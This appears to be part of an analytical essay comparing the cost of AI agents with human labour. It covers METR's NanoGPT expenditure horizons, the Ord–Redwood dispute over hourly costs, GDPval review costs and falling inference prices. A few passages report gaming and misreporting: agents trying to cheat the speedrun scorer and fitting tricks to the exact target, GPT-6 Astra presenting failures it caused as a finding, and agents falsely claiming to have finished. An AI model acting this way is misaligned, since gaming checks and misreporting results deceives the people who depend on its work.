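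The horizon is larger than the amount a buyer would sensibly spend on the agent. In the example, the agent's next dollar buys more than a human's only until it has spent $2,500. By then it has gained five points, which would have cost $5,000 in human labour, so the buyer saves $2,500 by using the agent up to that point and then hiring people. (This assumes that people can continue from the agent's work at their usual rate.)

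The right-hand end of the curves matters most for the feasibility clause. A system that has to outperform the best humans must reach high scores, and agents have tended to become expensive at those scores.

### The NanoGPT study

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

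To estimate the human price, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours in total and improved the speedrun time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, and METR scaled these estimates up because they were lower than what the contributors reported. The combined estimate was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. On the same basis, all the human work on the speedrun took about 1,650 hours and was worth about $250,000.

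The true price could be considerably higher. One contributor reported about 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over the year, none of which is in the estimate. Spread over that person's 18 records it comes to 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. (Elsewhere in the same post, METR describes this background work as only several days.)

Six models then worked alone, starting from record 78, from March 2026. Each had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chip time over five days. When METR re-ran the solutions, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 had a real gain of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, which is still far less than the $250,000 of human effort.

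Agents tried to cheat in early versions of the task, so METR put the timer and the scoring code out of their reach. In the final runs they still used some tricks fitted to the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. The speedrun's maintainer judged that roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth keeping. The published horizons aren't adjusted for this.

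The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed human price. If people charged $1,000 for a 1% gain, GPT-5.5's horizon would be only $160. If they charged $10,000, it would be $9,400. These figures make it possible to trace the model's curve, because at its horizon an agent has gained exactly what a human would have gained for the same money:

| GPT-5.5's spending | Gain | Human price of that gain, at $2,500 per 1% | Spending divided by human price |
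|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | $400 | 0.4 |
| $2,300 | 0.92% | $2,300 | 1 |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | $2,350 | 4 |

The cost of one run of one model rose from less than half the human price to four times that price, and the last $7,100 brought almost no improvement.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the agents' cost in most runs, so counting inference alone would have captured only 10% to 30% of their spending. METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments, but doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons dramatically. The human estimate leaves out chips. The two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on them across all their records, so including that spending would raise the human price by less than a tenth.

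The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents worked alone, so the study provides no evidence about how much people could save by working with them.

### Fixing the hardware instead of the budget

Jaffe and Sherburn did test Opus 5.5, and their result looks far more favourable to AI. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, which they keep secret so no model can train on them. The tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. On each task, either a human expert or the model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments on a single H100. Each run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

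Jaffe and Sherburn set a demanding human baseline. They recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on the field beforehand, had at least two attempt each task, and kept only the best attempt. For each model's run, they took the lower of the model's and the expert's final scores and compared how much chip time each had needed to reach it. If the expert needed all 40 hours of chip time to reach that score and the model passed it after 20, the model was twice as efficient. Averaged over the tasks, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

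This multiplier excludes both tokens and salaries, so it is not a cost ratio. But Jaffe and Sherburn also give the average cost of a run, which was $282 for Opus 5.5, including chip time and all the agents' tokens. An expert's run cost $9,123, nearly all of it salary. The ratio is 0.03, which is so low that the choice of wage barely matters. At GDPval's wage of $54 an hour, it would be about 0.07. It would be below 0.03 if the human cost included every attempt made to find the best one, about three per task.

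The same figures give a rough lower bound on the expenditure horizon. Suppose that Opus 5.5 achieves at least as much for $282 as an expert does for $9,123, and that spending more never makes its result worse. Then it is ahead whenever both have the same budget between those two amounts, and its horizon on these tasks is at least about $9,000. Spending more might well improve its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the earlier Opus 5 think longer between experiments, total cost rose by 53% and efficiency by an estimated 38%, although the efficiency gain could be due to chance.

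Some of the difference from the NanoGPT result comes from the newer model. Opus 4.8, the best performer on NanoGPT, was only 0.84 times as efficient as the experts on TasteVal. But its runs also cost only about $190 in tokens, so it came fairly close to the best experts for a small fraction of their price. On NanoGPT, the same model became the more expensive choice after $3,300.

The rest of the explanation probably lies in what each study holds fixed and how much had already been improved before the work started. METR compares what the agent and the human achieve for the same amount of money, which has to cover tokens and chips for the agent but only working time for the human. Jaffe and Sherburn give the AI systems and the experts the same chip, time limits and coding agent, so they compare only how well each side chooses experiments. Their tasks were also new, with many ordinary improvements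 still to find. When they had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, none contained a genuinely new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The agents on NanoGPT, by contrast, started from code that people had already made about 30 times faster, and METR believes that most recent human records there rest on original ideas. An agent that applies known methods quickly and cheaply would therefore do well on TasteVal but soon run out of improvements on NanoGPT.

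Both results can therefore be right, and work that confers power will include some of each kind. But that work will often lack clear scores like TasteVal's. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few tasks this too could be chance.

### Adding review and rework

In both of these studies, a program measures the result. Most professional work needs a person to judge it, and GDPval shows how much that adds to the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues had models attempt 220 tasks from 44 occupations, then asked experts to compare the results with a professional's work without knowing which was which. The professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361, while reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, worth $86.

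Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the output and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. With M for the model's cost, R for the review, H for the human's cost and w for the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work, the expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

If the professional instead keeps asking the model until its output is good enough, the expected cost is (M + R)/w. The table shows cost ratios, the inverse of the savings factors that Patwardhan and colleagues report.

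| Model | Share preferred (w) | Model's cost only | One try, then a human | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.0002 | 1.11 | 1.89 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 0.0008 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 0.0021 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 0.0021 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

On inference cost alone, GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than the professional. After the cost of review and rework is included, GPT-5 saves 15% with one try and 39% with repeated tries. GPT-4o is the cheapest model to run, but with those costs included, using it costs more than not using AI.

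GPT-5 cost about 76 cents a task, so making it free would hardly change the cost ratio. The ratio depends mainly on the share of the model's work that is acceptable (w) and the cost of review (R). Using a model saves money only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, about 24% here, where M is the model's cost and H is the cost of having a human do the task. As long as somebody spends $86 checking each result, even a perfect model has a cost ratio of 0.24. A higher wage hardly changes the ratio, because it raises the cost of review and rework along with the cost of the human alternative.

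Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their calculation includes no cost for reviewing the professional's work, although employers commonly review it. If that review also cost $86, GPT-5's ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.80 with one try and from 0.61 to 0.50 with repeated tries. The method is also harsh on GPT-5's losing entries, which experts most often described as acceptable but weaker than the human's.

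The calculation favors GPT-5 by leaving out the cost of catastrophic errors. Experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries, or fewer than 2% of all its entries, would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. But the saving from one try is only about $54 a task, so if reviewers missed all of these errors, an average loss of about $3,000 per error would cancel the saving.

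### Cheap work that falls short

All the models in that table date from 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested current ones on work that its own staff do. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

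Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. So a score of 65% does not mean that the buyer gets 65% of the work done for the price of the tokens. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report, and spotting the mistake requires someone who could have run the experiment properly.

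Under GDPval's formula, if none of the model's work is acceptable (w = 0), the buyer pays for the attempt, the review and the whole human job. With GDPval's average figures, that comes to 1.24 times the cost of using the human alone, even if the tokens cost almost nothing. A flawed draft can still save money, but on these figures only if correcting it takes the human less than 76% of the time the whole job would.

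The ratio can also fall quickly once a model becomes good enough. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work. On GDPval's figures, the cost ratio for a task falls from 1.24 to 0.24 when the model's output goes from never acceptable to always acceptable, even if token prices stay the same. If people then trust the model enough to stop checking its work, the ratio falls to about 0.002.

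## Whether the best systems are becoming dearer relative to human labour

A cost ratio of 0.03 for one model on one set of tasks doesn't show whether the next, more capable model will cost more or less relative to people. That trend matters for the feasibility clause because an APS system would probably be among the most capable systems of its day. If the best models cost more and more for each hour of human work they replace, APS systems could exist for years before they met reading (b), which requires the AI to be cheaper than people. Two analyses of METR's time-horizon data, published three months apart, came to opposite conclusions about the trend.

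### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that over the seven years of METR's trend, the leading models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Researchers had also made models far more efficient, but Ord worried that the cost per task could still have grown faster than the length of the tasks. METR's curve would then resemble Formula 1 racing, which shows what engineers can do at lavish expense but is a poor guide to ordinary cars.

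To test this, Ord defined a model's "hourly cost" as the cost of using it to complete a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon. The horizon is measured in the time a human would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon that completes a two-hour task for $20 has an hourly cost of $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes. An analyst can compare this figure directly with a wage.

Ord asked METR for its cost data to plot the cost of running each model against its release date. METR explained that the totals would be misleading, because it tries to measure the best performance a model can reach at any cost and so lets models keep running after they stop improving, sometimes for a long time. Ord instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that shows how each model's time horizon lengthens as more money is spent on each task.

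Write H(B) for the horizon a model reaches when it may spend up to B dollars on any one task. The hourly cost is then

hourly cost = B / H(B)

Ord marked two points on each model's curve. The sweet spot is where the ratio of budget to horizon, B / H(B), is lowest. At that point a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by 10%, and beyond it the horizon grows more slowly than the budget. Ord says marginal returns start to diminish at the sweet spot. They actually start to diminish a little earlier, and the average return peaks at the sweet spot, but this doesn't affect his figures. The saturation point is where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold Ord admits is somewhat arbitrary. He needed a point like this because METR's headline horizons come from the flat part of the curve.

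| Who does the work | Point on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Cheapest | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

The GPT-5 figures imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, so a horizon less than three times longer required about 24 times the budget. The cost of human labour rises only roughly in proportion to the length of the job, with an eight-hour job costing about eight times as much as a one-hour job.

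Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He concluded that unsustainable growth in spending explains part of METR's trend. He also concluded that the gap between what is possible and what is economical will widen, and that practical use of agents will fall further behind the headline horizons.

His case rests on the shape of the curves as well as the dollar figures. Every model's curve on the chart flattens, and an evaluator who looks for the best performance at any price will always report a point on the flat part. That headline number will overstate what a cost-conscious buyer can get, and the overstatement could grow if later models need larger budgets before their curves flatten.

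Ord listed serious weaknesses in his own evidence. METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from o1's, an older and particularly expensive model, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. At a third of the charted cost, o3 would cost $117 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 would cost $40 an hour on two-hour tasks. He had only a handful of models, fitted no trend line and did not plot hourly cost against release date. Some models also submitted their answers only at the last moment, so their curves looked flat while they were still making progress. A second METR chart, which covered more models and counted tokens instead of dollars, showed the same link between horizon and cost but a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. The essay calls this "moderate evidence". Ord called it "weak evidence of a noisy trend" when he answered readers' questions in *The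 Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The chart may also understate what models can do on small budgets, because it uses runs made with a large budget and counts any run still unfinished at a given cost as a failure. In its note on measures of agent capability, METR (2026) warns that a single run gives the same results as separate runs with different budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knew it had $5 would presumably approach a task differently from one that expected to have $500.

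### Longer tasks or a higher price for the same work

In February 2026 Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI, published Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which gives two reasons why models may cost more per task. They may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Or they may cost more as a fraction of the human price of the same task, and only this makes AI less competitive with people.

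Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour, and an old model does one-hour tasks for $4. Two new models can both do eight-hour tasks:

| Model | Task length | Human cost | AI cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $4 | 0.03 |
| New model A | 8 hours | $960 | $32 | 0.03 |
| New model B | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 0.5 |

Model A's bill is eight times the old one, entirely because the task is eight times longer. Developers could repeat that improvement many times without making AI uncompetitive. Model B's bill is 120 times the old one, because the task is eight times longer and the cost ratio is 15 times higher. A second such improvement would raise the cost ratio to 7.5, and hardly anyone would choose the model on price.

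The growth in cost per task equals the growth in task length multiplied by the growth in the cost ratio. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether costs double faster than horizons. If horizons doubled every four months and costs every three, then in a year horizons would grow 8-fold and costs 16-fold, so the cost ratio would double. Starting from 3%, the ratio would reach parity with people in about five years.

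Greenblatt expects each model's cost to grow in proportion to task length, as it does for people, up to a point beyond which further gains become expensive. More capable models mostly extend this proportional range, and he suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from such extensions. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a likely exception, since some of the key advances probably came from using much more inference relative to human cost. His graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of progress dominated. The proportional range may also be shorter in ordinary work than on tests. Engineers spend much of their time finding out what a task involves, and an agent that lacks their background knowledge may run up costs exploring many wrong approaches.

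### Redwood Research's reply

Redwood Research published a reply to Ord on 27 March 2026 with three analyses, based on METR's public run-by-run data. The reply defines the cost ratio as the inference cost of an average successful run divided by the human cost of the same task.

Redwood Research compared AI and human costs on tasks near the limit of each model's ability. For each model, it selected the tasks the model had completed whose length was between 0.79 and 1.29 times its 50% horizon. It estimated the cost of each successful run from the number of tokens, divided that by the cost of human labour for the same task, and took the median ratio. For current frontier models the median was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Narrowing or widening the range of task lengths did not change the trend. Ratios at the 80% horizon were also well below 1, although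 o1 and its preview version were notably more expensive there.

Another question is whether a few very expensive successes on long tasks push the time horizon up. If so, the ratio of AI cost to human cost should rise with task length, but among successful runs it fell. Redwood Research doesn't take this to mean that models are more efficient on long tasks, since they solve few of them, and probably the cheaper ones.

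The most informative analysis limits what the AI may spend. Redwood Research calculated an "affordable" horizon, the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. For a task of length t,

p(solved within the limit) = p(solved) × p(within the limit, given solved)

Each factor has its own fitted curve, because longer tasks are less likely to be solved but more likely to cost less than the limit when they are solved. If a model solves 60% of four-hour tasks and 90% of those successes cost less than the limit, the product is 54%, so the affordable horizon is a little over four hours. Redwood Research tried limits from a quarter of the human cost down to 1/32, which is $3.75 per human hour at Ord's wage of $120. Horizons had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, both with no limit and at every limit. If a rising cost ratio had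 driven the trend, the tightest limit should have slowed it sharply.

### Why the two methods disagree

Redwood Research's main criticism is that Ord's hourly cost is not the cost of any actual set of tasks. Ord divides B, the most a model is allowed to spend on any task in the test, including the longest, by the model's horizon, which is much shorter than the longest tasks it sometimes solves.

An invented model shows the effect. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks at seven lengths: 15 minutes, 30 minutes, and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The model solves half of the two-hour tasks, 67% of the one-hour tasks, 33% of the four-hour tasks and 11% of the 16-hour tasks, in line with METR's curve. Every success costs exactly $1 per human hour. Now limit its budget, count any success that would have cost more as a failure, and fit the curve again:

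| Budget per task | Fitted 50% horizon | Budget divided by horizon | Actual cost of successes per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.3 hours | $1.60 | $1 |
| $4 | 1.6 hours | $2.50 | $1 |
| $8 | 1.8 hours | $4.40 | $1 |
| $16 | 2.0 hours | $8.00 | $1 |

Raising the budget from $2 to $16 does not change the success rate on two-hour tasks, because a success on one never costs more than $2. The extra money pays for successes on tasks of four hours or more. METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, so those successes raise the 50% horizon. Dividing the budget by this horizon gives an hourly cost that appears to rise fivefold, although the actual hourly cost is constant.

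The same thing happened with GPT-5. It succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its fitted horizon reached that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. Above $10, most of the rise in its horizon, from about two hours to the roughly three and a half in METR's updated data, came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. A $10 success on a four-hour task costs only $2.50 per human hour, but dividing the same $10 by a horizon of 1.6 hours gives $6.25 per hour.

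Redwood Research applied a version of Ord's method to its own data and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, depending on the model. These were 9 to 64 times the median cost of successes near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models can create or hide a trend, so the method is a poor guide to both the level and direction of costs. But even $59 is less than half of Ord's $120 for a human. Much of the apparent closeness to human prices in the original chart therefore seems to have come from the estimated OpenAI prices that Ord had distrusted.

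Ord's calculation correctly measures how much a user must be willing to spend on any single task to reach the headline horizon. That could matter to someone with a fixed budget who can't tell long tasks from short ones in advance. But it doesn't measure what a typical task costs and can't support the conclusion that AI is becoming less competitive with people.

### How well the reply holds up

The 3% figure leaves out failures. A buyer pays for those too, so with success rate p, an average cost of c_s for successful attempts and c_f for failed ones,

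cost per solved task = c_s + c_f × (1 − p)/p

At the 50% horizon this is c_s + c_f, so 3% becomes 6% if failures cost as much as successes, and 33% if they cost ten times as much.

Failures can be very expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long computer tasks, such as repairing a broken scientific analysis or reproducing a program's behaviour from examples of its output, with up to three hours per run. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks, or 48%, close to the success rate at a 50% horizon. It spent an average of $101 on the tasks it solved and $664 on those it didn't, or about $820 in total per solved task, eight times the cost of the successes alone. Across the models, between 83% and 99% of spending went on tasks that the model never solved. If the same factor of eight applied to METR's tasks, the 3% would become about 24%.

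The design of that test makes failures unusually expensive. When an agent wrongly claims to have finished, the testing software sends it back to work, so failing runs can continue to the time limit. A buyer could stop earlier. Astra had solved 34 of its tasks within an hour and only two more by the end, so if spending is steady over time, a one-hour limit would have cut its cost per solved task to under $400. That wouldn't work for every model, since Hunyuan hy4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of more than two hours on the tasks they solved.

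Redwood Research repeated its first analysis with failed runs included. The medians rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, barely changed for most other models, and still showed no upward trend. But a median can stay low even when a few expensive runs make up most of the total cost. If nine attempts cost $1 each and a tenth costs $100, the median is $1 and the average is $10.90.

The spending limit avoids most of this problem. Suppose a buyer stops every attempt once it has cost 1/32 of the human price. At the affordable horizon, at least half of the attempts succeed, so the cost per solved task, including failures, is at most 1/32 divided by one half, or about 6% of the human price. This figure is an average over many tasks and assumes that the buyer can recognise success without paying for review. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes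 and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help only with the mixed third.

The price estimates are rough. METR's data give one token total per run, without separating input from output, so Redwood Research used the simple average of the input and output prices. When output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, this average can understate the true cost by a factor of at most 1.7, which would raise an estimate of 3% to 5%. It can overstate the cost by much more if the total includes cached tokens. Redwood Research checked the method against a few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found it reasonably accurate. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it also used a reseller's price that was twice what Anthropic charged. Errors like this make an older model look expensive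 and could hide a modest upward trend, though probably not one large enough to support Ord's conclusion.

The models also ran in different agent software. METR chooses the program for each model after testing on a small set of practice tasks, and may use a general-purpose program for one model and Claude Code or Codex for another. Some of the difference in cost between models therefore comes from the software. Redwood Research found no data that held the software constant, but argues that software would have to change costs by a factor of several to affect the trend noticeably. That argument is plausible but not certain, since GPT-5.5 cost about three times as much per success in Codex as in Cursor on Agents' Last Exam.

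The estimate of human cost may be the least reliable part of the ratio. METR's times come from skilled people who were new to the task, and METR says they probably overestimate what an expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a small comparison in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did. Measured against such maintainers at the same wage, a ratio of 3% would become 15% to 54%. With the eightfold allowance for failures as well, it would exceed 100%. Applying both adjustments in full would be too pessimistic for most work, but the 3% figure isn't a safe margin for every employer. These adjustments change the level of the ratio, but they would produce an upward trend only if failures, or the advantage of experienced staff, had become more important over time, and neither analysis shows that.

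### Spending more and working beyond the horizon

Even if the cost ratio hasn't risen so far, it could later. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord wrote in February 2026 that he wouldn't be surprised if horizons kept growing partly through higher spending on inference. Redwood Research agrees that this could happen but draws the opposite conclusion. If AI costs only a few per cent as much as human labour on tasks at today's horizons, developers could spend much more on inference, which would bring longer horizons sooner than the trend predicts.

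The size of that margin can be estimated from Greenblatt's guess that, in work that is easy to check, there is a range where eight times as much inference doubles the horizon. (Ord's readings for GPT-5 imply nearly the same rate.) The human cost doubles too, so each doubling of the horizon multiplies the ratio of AI cost to human cost by four. Letting that ratio rise from 3% to parity would allow two and a half doublings, or a horizon nearly six times longer. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, a company that insists on paying 3% of the human price would reach that horizon about eight months after one willing to pay the full price. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that the dispute affects when APS systems become cheaper than people more than whether they ever do.

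Trying to do very long tasks with a model whose horizon is short is much more expensive. In an earlier essay, Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work in a task. The success rate then halves with every additional horizon's length, and for a task of length t and a model with horizon h,

cost ratio = r × 2^(t/h)

where r is the cost of one attempt divided by the human cost. With r at 3%, the ratio is 6% at the horizon, about 1 at five times the horizon and about 31 at ten times. Halving the price of tokens would extend the affordable range by only one horizon. Ord now thinks, following a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, that success rates probably fall more slowly than this. With the curve Hamilton fitted, the break-even point moves out to about fifteen horizons, though only if retries are independent and success is free to check. On either curve, longer horizons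 do far more than lower prices to make long tasks affordable, and Ord accepts this point. An APS system that had to carry out month-long projects would therefore need a horizon of at least a few days, however cheap its tokens were.

### What is settled and what would settle the rest

Both sides accept that the best systems now spend more on a task than their predecessors did. Redwood Research has shown that dividing a budget by a time horizon does not give the hourly cost of the work, and Ord had already doubted the prices behind his most striking figures. On METR's software tasks, the evidence up to March 2026 is strongly against the claim that longer horizons depended on spending a growing share of what a human would cost. Ord commented on a draft of the reply, and METR's July note on measures doesn't address the dispute directly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*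 (2026) points out in answer to Ord that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls fast. So even if a later analysis found that the cost of frontier systems was rising relative to human labour, that would delay their becoming affordable, not prevent it permanently.

The evidence is thinner for the most capable models, for work other than software and for tasks longer than a day or two. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The reply's data also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may differ, since McFadyen and colleagues found that they make better use of large budgets. METR interprets their results as showing that new models mainly make it possible to solve tasks that earlier ones could hardly have solved at any price. That is consistent with Greenblatt's account, but it does not show how much those tasks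 cost.

METR could answer most of this with a new set of runs. It would need to give several models the same agent software and tell them their budgets, with separate runs at, say, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the human cost of each task. It would also have to publish the full cost of every run, including failures, with separate counts for each type of token. The tasks would have to extend well beyond 16 hours, and some of the human times should come from people who already know the project. Analysts could then plot the horizon at each percentage against release date. If the horizon at 3% grew as fast as the horizon at 100%, Redwood Research would be right about the newer models too. If it fell steadily further behind, Ord's worry would be justified, and the size of the gap would show how long buyers would have to wait.

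## How fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls

Ord and Redwood Research compared models that each ranked among the best of their day. A buyer who can wait can instead skip the first system able to do a job and, a year or two later, use a cheaper one that does it equally well. The frontier cost is the cost of running the most capable system at a given date, whatever it scores. The fixed-performance cost is the lowest cost at that date of reaching a fixed score on a particular test.

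For the feasibility clause, the frontier cost matters most when an APS system first becomes possible, because that system will probably be the most capable one available. After that, the fixed-performance cost matters more, because Carlsmith's standard for advanced capability refers to today's world and doesn't rise as AI improves. A later, cheaper system that matches the first one in all three properties is therefore also an APS system.

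### How one cost can fall while the other rises

Both movements appear in the models that Meta sold in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* (2026), a page comparing the company's models, gives Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 37 on the Intelligence Index at $2.39 per task. In the autumn Meta added Muse Wonder and Muse Ember. Muse Wonder achieved Meta's highest score, 44, at $6.95 per task, nearly three times the cost of Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Ember scored 36, one point below Muse Spark 1.3, at $0.14 per task, about a seventeenth of the cost.

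That comparison makes Ember look somewhat better than it should, because Spark ran at its highest effort setting, which is often poor value. The cost of a fixed level of performance depends on the cheapest model from any company that reaches it. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared four models that all scored 61 on an easier version of the index and cost between $0.55 and $1.23 per task. The cheapest was Muse Spark 1.3 at a lower effort setting.

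The two costs are linked. Let f be the factor by which the fixed-performance cost falls in a year, and let K be how many times more the new record score costs than last year's record, at the same date. Then

yearly growth in frontier cost = K / f

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a small improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the cost of the best result rises tenfold. On three tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, they found that this frontier cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though the cost of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10. If f is 5 and the frontier cost triples, K is 15. These frontier trends are based on only five to seven record-setting models per test.

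People charge the same each year to answer a fixed set of questions, so when the frontier cost on such a test rises, the ratio of the best models' cost to human cost rises too, although some of the money buys more correct answers. METR's tasks were different because the newer models that cost more were also doing longer jobs. The frontier cost does not always rise. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon did slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

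### Comparing the estimates

Estimates of how much the cost of a fixed level of performance falls each year range from about threefold to 900-fold. Epoch AI published the widest range in 2025, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. Gundlach and colleagues later published costs for whole tests, and Erol and colleagues tracked the cost of a correct answer. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning programming tasks, the cost of a given score halved about every two months. In a February 2026 reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain compared two models on FrontierMath.

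| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from models that reach a set score, on six tests | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole test at a set score | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 5.3 (science), 11.7 (mathematics), 4.7 (software) |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer, from a model or a human, whichever is cheaper | May 2024 to Feb 2025 | 24.5 (MATH-500), 3.23 (AIME 2024) |
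| WeirdML results | One task at a set score | Jul 2023 to Aug 2025 | About 64 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath | Apr to Dec 2025 | About 5 (3 in eight months) |

The disagreement arises mainly because a price per token ignores the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Denain concedes that this makes the 2025 estimate not ideal as evidence, and adds that the estimate is probably unusually prone to distortion by models trained on test questions or close copies of them.

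Short periods also produce extreme figures. The 900-fold estimate appears to come from GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI's data list four models that set successively lower prices for that score:

- GPT-4o, May 2024: $7.50 per million tokens
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: $6.00
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024: $2.19
- Phi 4, December 2024: $0.12

The price fell 62-fold in seven months. A trend fitted to these four models and extended to a full year gives a fall of roughly 900-fold. Without Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, the rate is about 29-fold a year. The 9-fold estimate covers a longer period, 18 months, in which the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on a programming test fell 27-fold. For matching GPT-4's original score on the science test, Epoch AI's figure is 40-fold a year.

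Gundlach and colleagues avoided the token problem by multiplying the tokens each model used on a test by archived prices from the cheapest provider. They then fitted

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) − g × t

where t is time in years and the yearly fall is e^g. The middle term allows for the higher cost of better scores. For their main estimates they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. With every model included, the yearly falls shrink to 3.8 in science, 7.0 in mathematics and 1.6 in software, so a buyer has to keep switching to the best bargain to get the faster rate. The software estimate is very uncertain. It uses 13 price points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50% a year, so these data cannot exclude no change at all.

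How fast the cost falls also depends on the score. Models in the highest band on GPQA Diamond became 31 times cheaper a year, while those in the lowest band became only 1.7 times cheaper. Scores that developers have only just reached may leave the most room for savings. If so, the cost of running an APS system could fall quickly at first, but the highest bands also have the shortest price histories.

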